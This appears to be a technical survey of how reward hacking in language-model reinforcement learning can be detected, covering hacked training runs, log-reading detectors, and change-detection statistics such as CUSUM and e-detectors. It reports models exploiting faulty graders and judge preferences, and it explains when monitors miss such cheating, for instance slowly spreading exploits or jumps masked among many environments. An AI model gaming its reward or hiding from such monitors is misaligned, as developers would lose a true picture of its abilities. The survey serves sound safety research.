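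At onset, the visible reward kept climbing in all six runs while the clean score levelled off or fell. In the two runs without hacking, the visible reward and the clean score stayed close together. A detector given only the visible reward would have had to rely on the shape of the curve, which depended on the flaw. For favoured words on HealthBench, the shortcut's prevalence rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The format shortcut on VerInstruct took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, apparently because the format was hard for the model to produce. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the format in 66% of trials, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A flaw that the model learns this slowly would add a gentle slope to the reward curve, with no jump to detect. A larger bonus mostly made onset earlier and had little effect on how fast the shortcut spread afterwards.

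The hacking also hurt performance on a separate test of instruction following. The model that learned self-praise scored 23.7%, compared with 33.3% for a model trained on VerInstruct with the clean score alone.

### Detectors that read the answers

Wang and colleagues used the six hacked runs to compare detectors. Their own is a language-model agent that reads each step's prompts, answers, visible rewards and rubrics from the training log, but not the clean scores. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a possible shortcut, counts how often the shortcut occurs at different steps and narrows down when it starts to spread. The other detectors were Claude Code, a general coding agent, run on four different models, and a simpler monitor that reads three answers and their reasoning at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

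| Detector | Onsets located | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Log-reading agent, better of two models | 6 of 6 | 120 steps |
| Claude Code, four models | 6 of 6 | 198 to 420 steps |
| Step-wise monitor | 3 of 6 | 217 steps over three runs |
| Step-wise monitor that also sees the reward | 3 of 6 | 300 steps over three runs |

The format run accounts for 82 of the agent's 120 steps. In that run, the shortcut spread so gradually that the reference interval is 142 steps wide, and the agent's estimate still fell inside it. A search cost about five cents.

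Seeing the reward did not help the step-wise monitor, but this comparison did not test whether reward curves are useful. The monitor saw a number beside each of 48 answers, judged each step separately and had no way to calculate a trend. None of the detectors worked from the reward curve alone. The comparison also provides no false alarm rate, because every run contained hacking, and no detection delay, because the agent had access to the whole log. The agent succeeded by measuring how the answers changed over time, which suggests that counts of words and formats would be worth recording alongside the reward.

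Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, test what the score depends on instead of tracking it. They change an answer's format while keeping its content, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points, and then change the content while keeping the format. If the score depends mostly on the format, they flag the answer. The score alone is not enough because a judge can give similar scores to answers that people rate very differently. In one pair of examples, the judge gave a repetitive answer full of bullet points 8.2 out of 10 and a clear summary 8.1, while people gave them 5.1 and 7.9.

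On 1,200 examples from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, the method had a precision of 74.2% (the share of flags that were right) and a recall of 78.6%. In older kinds of reinforcement learning, such as Atari games and simulated robots, the figures were 78.4% and 81.7%. In runs with ten checkpoints, warnings came a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality. These models were exploiting real preferences of the judges, not planted ones, so the result is more relevant to ordinary training than most in this section. Tracking how well the judge's scores agreed with human ratings did almost as well, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.694 against 0.734. Both approaches need either human ratings or rewritten answers, which a reward curve doesn't contain.

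### Held-out scores and early estimates

The highest detection rates in this group of studies come from a simulation. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping a training job when its score on a separate evaluation falls twice in a row. This rule caught 99.3% of hacking jobs, with a false alarm rate of 1.5%. A rule that stopped jobs when the training loss levelled off caught 38.3%, with a false alarm rate of 24.7%. Its precision of 57.0% was practically the same as that of stopping every job of the relevant type at a fixed point, so the plateau did not help identify hacking.

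Zhang and colleagues produced these figures from simulated curves, without training a model. They based the curves on earlier measurements of how quality declines when a model over-optimises a learned reward. In the hacking jobs, the evaluation score peaks between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declines, while the visible reward keeps rising. In the healthy jobs, the evaluation score keeps rising, with some noise. The simulation gives the visible reward the same shape in both cases, so that reward cannot distinguish them. The results show that the rule works well if real evaluation scores behave this way and are measured often. When evaluations came at every 30% of progress instead of every 15%, the rule saved less than 1% of the planned computing time.

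All these methods detect hacking only once it is common enough to measure. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to predict it while it was still rare. The reward curve can't reveal hacking at that stage. If 1% of rollouts hack, the pass rate rises by at most one percentage point, while sampling noise in a batch of 256 rollouts with a pass rate of 35% has a standard deviation of about three points.

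The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on programs that exploit faulty graders. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples, so there was no reward curve. At successive checkpoints, they started the model's reasoning with a few words taken from a copy already trained to cheat. They measured how often this led to an exploit and how likely the model was to begin that way on its own, then combined the two into an estimate of its natural exploit rate. Early estimates were between 100 and 100,000 times too low, but their trend over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the kinds of exploit that later exceeded a 10% rate from those that did not. There were only 16 cases, however, and eight of the ten that stayed at or below 10% came from models that had never trained on exploits, so the researchers consider the task too easy.

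They also examined how the first exploits arose. Of the 56 exploits found at an early checkpoint, 62.5% followed reasoning that contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". In these cases, the model had apparently tried to solve the problem and accidentally written code that fooled the grader. By a later checkpoint, when the exploit rate had reached 6.6%, only 16.7% of exploits followed reasoning without such words.

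## How legitimate tasks learn, and why many look anomalous

Reward curves also jump when a model learns legitimately. A model can fail at a family of tasks for hundreds of training steps and then master it abruptly, while it learns other tasks so slowly that their curves look flat. A detector that treats either pattern as a fault will flag many sound environments. A simple calculation shows how these patterns can arise, and both occur in experiments with real language models.

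### A one-parameter illustration

This calculation is only an illustration and leaves out nearly everything about a real language model. Suppose that one number, θ, sets the pass rate p on a task through the logistic curve p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Policy gradient methods, which include GRPO, change θ in proportion to how much the expected reward would rise if θ rose slightly. For this curve, that slope is p(1 − p). With learning rate η,

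dθ/dt = η p(1 − p)

dp/dt = η p²(1 − p)²

When p is small, learning is slow for two reasons. The model rarely succeeds, so there is little success to reinforce, and any change in θ moves the pass rate only slightly. Both effects weaken as p rises, so the curve accelerates. The time it takes to get from a starting pass rate p₀ to one half is

T = 1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)

For small p₀ this is roughly 1/p₀. With η = 1, a task that starts at 10% reaches one half after 13 time units, and a task that starts at 0.1% takes 1,013. The slower task stays below 10% for about 1,000 of those units, then goes from 10% to 90% in 27. On a chart of the whole run, its curve looks like a flat line with a step.

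The equation applies equally to a cheat, because the update depends only on which rollouts earned reward. If an honest solution and a cheat start out equally rare, they produce the same curve.

Tasks also differ in their starting pass rates. Suppose that near zero the density of starting pass rates p is proportional to p^(a−1), so that the share of tasks starting below x is proportional to x^a. A task takes longer than t to take off if it starts below about 1/t, so the share of tasks that have not taken off by time t is proportional to t^(−a). This power-law tail shrinks much more slowly than the tail of a bell curve. With a = 0.5, quadrupling t only halves the share. The average time to take off is infinite if a is 1 or less, and its standard deviation is infinite if a is 2 or less. In a real run both are finite because the run ends, but they depend heavily on when it ends.

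Some evidence supports this assumption about starting rates. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied fixed models that attempt each problem many times. They proved that, under mild conditions, the average failure rate after k attempts falls as k^(−b) exactly when the density of single-attempt success rates near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). The open Pythia models showed this pattern on 128 mathematics problems. But when the task was to get past a model's safety training, Llama 3 8B had no such tail of very low success rates, because every prompt eventually worked. Buyers of environments can also remove this tail by requiring a minimum starting pass rate. If the minimum were 2%, as some of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted, no task in the illustration would wait longer than 57 units.

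### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

The calculation so far leaves out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for pass/fail rewards, the update from one group is

standard deviation × (average direction of passing rollouts − average direction of failing rollouts)

where a rollout's direction is the parameter change that would make it more likely. Without the division, the standard deviation in this formula would be squared. In the illustration, and with very large groups, the push on θ therefore changes from p(1 − p) to √(p(1 − p)), which is 32 times as large at a pass rate of 0.1%. The equations become

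dp/dt = η (p(1 − p))^(3/2)

T = 2(1 − 2p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀))

With division by the standard deviation, the wait is roughly 2/√p₀. It exceeds t only if the starting success probability p₀ is below about 4/t², so the share of tasks still waiting is proportional to t^(−2a). This tail is thinner than without the division, but still a power law. The division doesn't change which behaviour the algorithm favours. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO still maximises a quantity that always rises with the success probability.

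Real groups are small, so the hardest tasks lose part of this benefit. If the pass rate p is far below 1/G, where G is the group size, nearly every group that contains a pass contains exactly one. Bay and Yearick's exact formula for finite groups then gives an average push of about p√(G − 1), again proportional to p. For these tasks, the wait grows as 1/p₀ and the tail returns to t^(−a). With groups of 16, the square-root rule fails for tasks that start below about 6%.

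| Starting pass rate | Time to 50%, no division | With division, very large groups | With division, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 5 | 6 |
| 1% | 108 | 20 | 33 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 63 | 268 |

A developer would tune the learning rate separately for each method, so the useful comparisons are within a column. Starting at 0.1% instead of 10% makes the wait 76 times as long without division, 12 times as long with division and very large groups, and 47 times as long with division and groups of 16.

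Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 tasks of this one-parameter kind for 150 steps, taking the starting pass rates from a language model's results on real mathematics problems. The hardest quarter of the tasks reached an average pass rate of 99% with division and 88% without it. They did not train a language model in this test, and each task had its own parameter, so learning one task could not affect another.

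The illustration is also optimistic because its pass rate never falls, while the pass rate on a legitimate task can fall before it rises. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a problem with several possible actions in which the best action's score drops for a long initial period while worse actions gain.

### Abrupt rises in language-model training

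Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, produced long plateaus and abrupt rises in real training runs. They borrowed the word "grokking" from supervised learning, where it describes a model that memorises its training examples and only much later begins to generalise. Their main tasks came from Manufactoria, a puzzle game about building factories that sort robots. They rewrote the game in their own programming language, so no model could have seen solutions in that form. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed every problem in one family, even with 128 attempts at each.

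Training on a pass/fail reward produced no learning, as expected with a pass rate of zero. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test passed. This reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with the full pass rate still below 0.01%. When they switched back to the pass/fail reward, however, the model could learn from it. The full pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Each step used 768 rollouts, so a monitor would have recorded at most a handful of passes per step before the rise.

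The pattern also appeared with Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different family, and with another type of Manufactoria puzzle. It appeared again when Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, where the pass rate on 6,000 training problems jumped to 70% around step 200 without any partial credit. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the pass rate never rose sharply, even with partial credit.

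The bouncing-ball result is unlikely to come from a flaw in the grader. The trained model solved 60–70% of problems that combined skills it had practised separately, but almost none that required a new kind of solution, such as perfectly periodic motion. If the model had been exploiting the grader, it should have scored well on both kinds of problem.

### When easier tasks unlock harder ones

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves that plateaus and sudden rises can arise from the mix of tasks alone. In its setting, the model receives a starting state and a list of L moves, applies the moves in order, and earns a reward only if the final state is right. The model can already perform any single move but has to learn which one comes next. If Δ is roughly its chance of getting one step right, the pass rate is about Δ^L, and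 the training signal is proportional to Δ^L(1 − Δ).

Small gains in the success rate on each step, Δ, can therefore greatly raise the pass rate on long tasks. If Δ rises from 90% to 99%, the pass rate on 5-step tasks goes from 59% to 95%, and on 35-step tasks from 2.5% to 70%. Practice on short tasks improves Δ, so it can also cause a sharp rise in the pass rate on a long task. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum, since easier tasks prepare the model for harder ones without anyone arranging them in order.

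The theorem covers a mix in which each task length is R times the one before. A length becomes "visible" when its pass rate reaches 1% and "mastered" at 99%. If the gaps are large (formally, if R grows without limit as the number of possible states d grows), then apart from logarithmic factors

wait between mastering one length and seeing the next ≈ (longest length / η) × d^(C−1)

time from visible to mastered ≤ (longest length / η) × the new length

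The constant C measures how strongly the model's existing skill separates right moves from wrong ones. When d is large, the wait is far longer than the rise, so the curve shows a plateau followed by a jump. If R stays bounded, the wait is shorter by a power of d, and progress moves fairly smoothly from one length to the next.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The network has a single attention layer, which at the start has not learned which move to choose. The network already performs single moves almost perfectly, and training does not change that ability. Training follows the exact average gradient, without sampling noise or GRPO's division. The moves must form a particular kind of mathematical group, and d must tend to infinity. Tasks differ only in length, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge is a major limitation, since hard problems often need rarer skills as well as more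 steps.

The theorem also assumes that moves made in the wrong order, or repeated, almost never lead to the right final state, so a reward nearly always means that the model followed the intended steps. The plateaus and jumps therefore arise where there are practically no shortcuts to exploit.

Huang and colleagues also trained two Qwen models with GRPO to multiply numbers. The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, exceeded 90% within 100 steps when it trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers. On five-digit numbers alone, it stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. In mixes with small gaps between lengths, such as every length from three to nine digits, longer multiplications began to improve soon after shorter ones. With large gaps, such as three, six and nine digits, long plateaus appeared and the hardest length stayed at zero. These runs support the predicted order and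 the effect of gaps, but don't test the formula for how long a plateau lasts.

An environment's reward curve can change because of other environments in the run. Sun and colleagues found that training on pattern-matching puzzles let the model go on to master their main family, which also involves patterns. An equally difficult family about comparing numbers did not help, so similar difficulty isn't enough for one family to help another. If a team adds helpful tasks from one supplier, another supplier's flat curve may suddenly rise even though nobody has changed that supplier's environments.

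### Tasks the model learns and then loses

Models also lose the ability to solve tasks during training. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model and tested it on 976 separate problems. They counted a problem as solvable if at least one of 256 attempts was right. Before training, 265 problems were unsolvable. Of these, 134 became solvable at one or more of six checkpoints, but only 38 were solvable at the end. By then, 152 of the 711 problems solvable before training had become unsolvable.

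Some of this movement is sampling noise. If a problem's true success rate has not changed and the two sets of 256 attempts contain one success between them, that success is equally likely to fall in either set, so going from no successes to one is weak evidence of learning. Five successes would all fall in the later set only about 3% of the time. Of the 134 problems, 11 ever went from no successes to five or more, and chance may explain a few of those because 265 problems were checked six times. The evidence for the losses is stronger, because 32 of the lost problems had at least five successes before training.

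These were test problems, not training tasks, and they came from a single run. *RLoop* (2025) describes a similar pattern: the model at first learns new problems faster than it forgets old ones, but later forgets about as fast as it learns. Pass rates can also fall across a whole environment. In one of Sun and colleagues' Manufactoria runs, the pass rate collapsed when training continued after the model had mastered the puzzles. A drop in a reward curve is therefore no better evidence of a fault in the environment than a rise.

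### How unequal learning speeds are

A monitor needs to know how much learning speed normally varies to decide whether a model is learning an environment unusually fast or slowly. There appears to be no published distribution of learning speeds across individual training tasks, environments or suppliers, so the power-law tail above is still only derived from assumed starting rates.

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) gives averages for three groups of prompts that an earlier study had labelled easy, learnable and unlearnable. Over 120 training steps, and averaged over five runs, the reward rose at these rates:

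| Group | Prompts | Rise in reward per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 586 | 0.367 |
| Learnable | 159 | 0.110 |
| "Unlearnable" | 156 | 0.033 |

The supposedly unlearnable prompts improved on average in all five runs, though the easy prompts improved 11 times as fast. Each prompt came up only about seven times per run, so the slope for a single prompt is very noisy. The averages don't show whether all 156 slow prompts improved a little or a few improved a lot.

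*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) comes closest to giving a distribution of learning times. It records the step at which GRPO first solved each prompt. The median was step 163 and the 90th percentile was step 278, a ratio of 1.7. A power-law tail with an exponent of 1 would give a ratio of 5. The lower ratio does not rule out a heavy tail, because the first solve also depends on when training reached the prompt, and the figures exclude prompts the model would have solved after the run ended.

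### What this does to a three-standard-deviation rule

Suppose a monitor flags an environment when its pass rate rises more than three standard deviations above its own baseline. If the baseline is 0.1% and each window contains 400 rollouts, the expected number of passes is 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.63, so three passes trigger the flag. The rule therefore flags a legitimate task when its pass rate has barely reached 1%, and it will flag practically every task that starts out hard and is eventually learned. Even if the true pass rate stays at 0.1%, chance produces three or more passes in 0.8% of windows, about six times the rate expected under a normal distribution.

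Comparing the jump with those of other environments in the same window creates a different problem. If a fraction f of environments jump by the same amount and the rest do not change, each jump lies √((1 − f)/f) standard deviations above the mean. When 20 of 1,000 environments jump, all 20 are seven standard deviations above the mean and are flagged. When more than 100 jump together, for instance because the model has just learned a skill they all require, none is flagged. An environment where the model had begun to cheat in that window would also go unnoticed if its jump was the same size.

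Replacing the mean and standard deviation with the median and the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median) solves this masking problem. A minority of large jumps barely affects the median-based measures, so an environment where the model is cheating would still stand out. But every environment where reward rose sharply for legitimate reasons in the same window would also stand out, so the robust version produces more false alarms when many tasks improve sharply at once.

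Taking logarithms of waiting times helps, because if the waits have a power-law tail, their logarithms have an exponential distribution, whose mean and standard deviation are finite for any a. But 1.8% of an exponential distribution lies more than three standard deviations above its mean, compared with 0.13% of a normal distribution, so a three-standard-deviation rule would flag about 18 of every 1,000 sound environments, all for learning slowly. The rule could never flag an environment for learning too fast, because the fastest possible task is only one standard deviation below the mean. A laboratory with enough comparable past runs could use their percentiles instead, which would avoid assuming a particular distribution.

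Pass rates need a different scale. Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts Live on an Arc*, recommend arcsin √p, where p is the pass rate. With n rollouts, the sampling variance on this scale is about 1/(4n) at almost any pass rate, whereas on the log-odds scale it grows without limit near 0% and 100%. With 400 rollouts in each window, a rise from 46% to 54% is 2.3 standard deviations on the arcsine scale. A rise from 2% to 10% is 5.1, which makes it much harder to explain by chance. They used the scale to choose training tasks and did not test it for finding faulty ones.

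The arcsine scale corrects for sampling noise, but jumps on legitimate tasks are real changes in the pass rate. A rise from 1% to 99%, like the one Sun and colleagues observed, is still more than 50 standard deviations on this scale with 768 rollouts at each end.

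## Detecting a change in one environment's reward stream

A three-standard-deviation rule tests each window of rollouts separately. Sequential change detection, a branch of statistics that grew out of factory inspection, adds up evidence over time, so it can find shifts too small to stand out in any single window. Its theory also gives the shortest average delay a detector can achieve at a given rate of false alarms. These results are mathematical, and the simplest ones apply to streams that are stable until the change. Nobody appears to have published a test of these methods on the rewards of individual environments in language-model training.

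### Adding up the evidence

The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Suppose an environment normally has a pass rate of p₀, and a developer wants to know if it rises to p₁. At each step the monitor counts k passes in n rollouts and calculates how much better p₁ explains that count than p₀ does:

log-likelihood ratio = k ln(p₁/p₀) + (n − k) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

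It then updates a running score, which starts at zero:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + log-likelihood ratio)

The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold b. Without the floor at zero, a long normal period would push S far below zero and delay the alarm after a real change.

With 64 rollouts per step, p₀ = 30% and p₁ = 50%, the log-likelihood ratio for a step with k passes is 0.847k − 21.5. A typical normal step has 19 passes and subtracts 5.4, so the score stays near zero. If the pass rate jumps to 50% and each step has 32 passes, the score rises from zero to 5.6, 11.2 and 16.7 over three steps.

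The threshold b determines the average run length, which is the mean number of steps on a normal stream before a false alarm. Setting b to the natural logarithm of the desired average run length is enough to guarantee it. For an average of one false alarm per million steps, b is 13.8. The example above reaches this threshold on the third step after the change.

A lower threshold gives faster detection but more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a simulated stream whose noise has a standard deviation of 1 and whose mean rises by 0.1 at step 500, a change that is invisible on a chart. A CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected the rise after 60 steps, but a threshold of 1 would have produced a false alarm at step 112.

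In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden worked out how good this trade-off can be. Much of his early work on the subject came out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*. He showed that when false alarms are rare, the best possible detection delay is roughly

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / information per step

and that CUSUM achieves it. The information per step is the average log-likelihood ratio after the change:

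information = n × [p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))]

Its unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. For an environment that starts at 30% and gets 64 rollouts a step, the formulas give:

| Pass rate after the change | Information per step (nats) | Delay at one false alarm per 1,000 steps | Delay at one false alarm per million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 0.06 | 115 steps | 229 steps |
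| 35% | 0.37 | 19 steps | 37 steps |
| 40% | 1.4 | 4.8 steps | 9.6 steps |
| 50% | 5.6 | 1.2 steps | 2.5 steps |

These are approximations for rare false alarms. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, prove an upper bound on the average delay that needs no such approximation. At one false alarm per million steps, the bound is 3.8 steps for the rise to 50% and 264 steps for the rise to 32%.

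Raising the average run length from 1,000 steps to a million makes false alarms a thousand times rarer but only doubles the detection delay. The longer delay is worth accepting because the time to the first false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution. During a run of 1,000 steps, a normal environment has a 63% chance of a false alarm if the average run length is 1,000 steps, and a 0.1% chance if it is a million. A laboratory that watches thousands of environments would still see some false alarms at the lower rate.

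Sampling noise rarely makes a large shift hard to detect. If a cheat raises an environment's average reward from 30% to 50%, the change is detectable within a few steps, even with a very strict threshold.

### Shifts of unknown size and rollouts that are not independent

A developer rarely knows in advance how large a shift will be. The CUSUM tuned to 50% rises only when more than about 40% of rollouts pass. If the pass rate goes to 35% and stays there, the score keeps returning to zero. A developer can instead run several CUSUMs, each tuned to a different shift, and average the exponentials of their scores. Shin and colleagues prove that this average keeps the guarantee on false alarms. With ten CUSUMs, averaging raises the threshold for the best-tuned one by at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats. An increase of 2.3 nats delays detection by 0.4 steps for the rise to 50% and 38 steps for the rise to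 32%.

The table also depends on the 64 rollouts in a training step being independent, and they usually aren't. More likely, the model attempts four tasks 16 times each, and some tasks are much harder than others. If task pass rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points around the average of 30%, the variance of the total pass count is about 5.5 times what independent rollouts would give. The 64 rollouts then carry about as much information as 12 independent ones, and the delay in detecting a rise to 50% goes from 2.5 steps to about 14.

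A monitor that ignores this overdispersion will raise false alarms, which are a worse problem than delay. By a normal approximation, about one step in 200 would by itself push the score past 13.8 just because it drew easy tasks, far more often than the intended one in a million. Comparing each task with its own earlier pass rate removes most of the extra variance, but needs a history for every task.

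### Learning moves the baseline

All these calculations treat p₀ as fixed, but training is meant to raise it. Suppose the pass rate in a sound environment starts at 30% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point per step. After about 100 steps, it crosses the level at which the CUSUM begins to rise, and the alarm comes by about step 120. The same will happen in every environment where the model learns enough, so the average run length of a million steps no longer applies.

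In the coding experiments by Wong and colleagues, the model's honest pass rate had risen from 20% to about 35% by the time hacking began. With 256 rollouts a step, that difference gives 15.6 nats of evidence per step. Honest learning would therefore have triggered a CUSUM with a baseline of 20% almost at once, or within about five steps if the grouping of rollouts by task cut the information to a fifth.

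A moving baseline creates a different problem. *KL explosion*, a documentation page for rlwatch, the open-source monitor whose variance rule freezes its baseline, describes an alarm for how far the model has moved from a reference version. By default, the alarm compares the current value with the mean and standard deviation of the last 100 steps and warns at three standard deviations. It can also use a frozen baseline.

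If a developer applied the rolling rule to pass rates, slow learning would rarely trigger it. But once a steady climb has lasted 100 steps, the latest value is only about 1.7 standard deviations above the window's mean, however steep the climb, because a steeper climb also raises the standard deviation. A sudden jump would trigger the rule at first, but after ten steps at the new level the window would contain enough high values for the rule to stop triggering, and anyone who checked only after that would see a normal reading.

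*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends setting fixed warning thresholds before the run on quantities other than the average reward. One is entropy, the randomness of the model's word choices, and a steady fall from about 0.4 towards 0.05 is a bad sign. Another is the standard deviation of rewards, which approaches zero when the rollouts in each group stop differing. According to the guide, most failed runs show such signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. These thresholds are meant to catch runs that collapse. They do not distinguish cheating from success, since both can bring the standard deviation to zero.

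### Monitoring departures from an expected curve

A more direct remedy is to predict the pass rate at each step and look for departures from the prediction. In the CUSUM formula, a forecast made from earlier data replaces p₀, and the forecast plus the shift to be detected replaces p₁. Xie and colleagues describe the general version, in which the probabilities before and after the change may depend on everything observed so far. The formula for the delay still holds under certain conditions, but the information per step is now the long-run average of the new log-likelihood ratios.

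The forecast could come from a line fitted to recent steps. With 64 independent rollouts per step and a pass rate near 30%, a line fitted to the last 50 steps predicts the next step's true pass rate with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, even if the true curve is straight. That error hardly matters for detecting a jump to 50%, but a CUSUM tuned to a two-point rise can't distinguish a real rise from a forecast that is two points too low. Small shifts are hard to detect mainly because nobody can predict a learning curve that precisely, and waiting longer doesn't help if the forecast stays wrong.

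The line also follows the rise in reward from any exploit that spreads slowly. In the run where Wang and colleagues rewarded a particular answer format, a line refitted every step would have included most of the gradual rise in the normal trend.

Abrupt learning causes the opposite error, a false alarm. In the puzzle runs by Sun and colleagues, a line fitted to the long plateau would not have predicted the jump that followed. Earlier runs on the same environment could show that a jump is normal, but its timing is hard to predict. If the forecast puts the jump at step 450 and it happens at step 400, the forecast is wrong by almost the whole height of the curve for 50 steps. Allowing for a jump anywhere between those steps would avoid the false alarm, but it would also miss a cheat that the model discovered during them.

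### Bayesian change-point detection

A developer may also prefer not to specify pass rates at all. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, estimate how long ago the last change happened. Their algorithm keeps a probability for every possible run length, meaning the number of steps since the last change, and updates these probabilities when new data arrive:

1. For each run length, calculate how probable the new pass count is, using only data from that run.
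2. Multiply the result by the current probability of that run length and by 1 − H, where H is the chance of a change at any given step. This gives the probability that the run continues.
3. Multiply by H instead and add up the results over all run lengths. This gives the probability that a new run has begun.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they sum to one.

For pass counts, the monitor only needs the number of passes and failures in each possible run. If most of the probability moves to short runs, something has probably changed. Adams and MacKay tried the method on magnetic measurements from a drilled well, daily returns of the Dow Jones index in the 1970s, and dates of British coal-mining disasters. In the well data, the detected changes closely matched abrupt shifts in the average.

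The method assumes that the data between two changes come from one fixed distribution. A pass rate that climbs smoothly from 30% to 50% over 200 steps violates this assumption, and the algorithm can describe the climb only as flat stretches separated by jumps. If H is 1/250, a rough calculation suggests two or three such stretches, even though the pass rate never jumped. The algorithm accepts other models of the data, so the developer could let each stretch have its own slope, but the algorithm would then report a change whenever learning sped up or levelled off. The probabilities also depend on H and do not by themselves guarantee any average run length.

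*Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) applies the algorithm to rewards in a simpler problem, where a player repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs sometimes switch. In that problem, a change in an option's payoff means that the option has changed. In language-model training, the reward also depends on the model's skill, so a change in reward doesn't by itself show that the environment has changed.

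### Tests for correlated rewards

In many reinforcement learning problems, an agent receives a reward at every time step of an episode, and these rewards are correlated. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, designed a test for this case. They record many episodes from a trained agent and estimate the average reward at each time step, along with the matrix Σ of variances and correlations between time steps. New rewards then receive the weights

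weights = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹

where 1 is a column of ones. If rewards at different steps are uncorrelated, each weight is simply one divided by the variance. Suppose an episode has two steps with variances of 1 and 100, and both average rewards fall by the same amount. The weighted sum separates the fall from the noise five times as well as the plain average, which the noisy step dominates.

To set the threshold, Greenberg and Mannor draw whole episodes at random from the recorded data, which preserves the correlations within each episode, and simulate the monitor on them many times. They tested the method on three simulated control problems: balancing a pendulum, a running two-dimensional cheetah and a walking humanoid. The false alarm rate stayed close to the intended 5% per 30 or 50 episodes. When they increased the penalty for the agent's movements, their tests detected the fall in reward in every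 run, usually within a few episodes, while CUSUM and two other standard tests mostly missed it. A test on the plain average missed the change in the pendulum problem even when the penalty tripled.

Greenberg and Mannor explicitly address the period after training, and the agent in their experiments was already trained. Their recorded episodes would not be a valid reference for a model that is still learning. Most language-model tasks also give one reward at the end of a rollout, so there are no time steps to weight. The resampling idea is easier to transfer, because a developer could resample whole groups of 16 rollouts instead of single ones. This would preserve the correlation between attempts at the same task and give a more accurate threshold for CUSUM.

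### E-detectors and an upper limit on honest performance

Unlike the methods above, e-detectors can tolerate some learning without a forecast. Formally, an e-detector is a score that is never negative and that satisfies, for every rule for when to stop and every distribution that counts as normal,

average score at stopping ≤ average number of steps before stopping

If the monitor stops when the score reaches one million, the left side is at least a million, so the right side must be too. This argument by Shin and colleagues gives the guarantee on false alarms without requiring rewards to be independent or to keep the same distribution.

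For pass rates, "normal" could mean that the expected pass rate at each step, given everything so far, is at most some ceiling m. One e-detector for this case is

M(t) = (M(t − 1) + 1) × (observed pass rate / m)

The method works like a series of bets. At each step, the monitor adds one unit to its running total, then multiplies the total by the observed pass rate divided by m. As long as the expected pass rate is no higher than m, the bets make no profit on average, so the expected total after 1,000 steps is at most 1,000. A step with no passes would reduce the total to zero, which a more cautious bet avoids.

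The pass rate can rise, fall or fluctuate below the ceiling without affecting the guarantee. Shin and colleagues illustrate this with the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They defined normal as losing by at least one point a game on average and set the average run length to at least 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

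The e-detector is slower than a CUSUM because its weaker assumptions allow all 64 rollouts in a step to pass or fail together. With a ceiling of 40% and one false alarm per million steps, its delay formula gives about 64 steps to detect a rise to 50%. A CUSUM needs about 11 for the same rise if the rollouts are independent. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) proves a lower limit on the delay under assumptions of this kind. Here that limit is also about 64 steps, so a better detection formula would not shorten the delay much. For a rise to 90%, the e-detector's delay is 17 steps.

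Choosing the ceiling is harder than running the detector. A model that honestly exceeds the ceiling will set off the alarm, so the developer needs an independent estimate of how well an honest model could do, perhaps from a stronger model's results on a version of the environment that people have checked by hand. The ceiling may rise during the run, as long as the developer sets each value before seeing that step's rewards. Setting a generous ceiling is easier than predicting an exact curve, but the detector will miss any cheating that keeps the pass rate below the ceiling.

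### Changes in the tasks

A reward curve can also shift because the model is attempting different tasks. Retiring easy tasks lowers an environment's average, and bringing them back as a refresher raises it. If half the tasks have a pass rate of 70% and the other half 10%, bringing back the easy half makes the curve jump from 10% to 40%, which looks as if the model has found a way to cheat.

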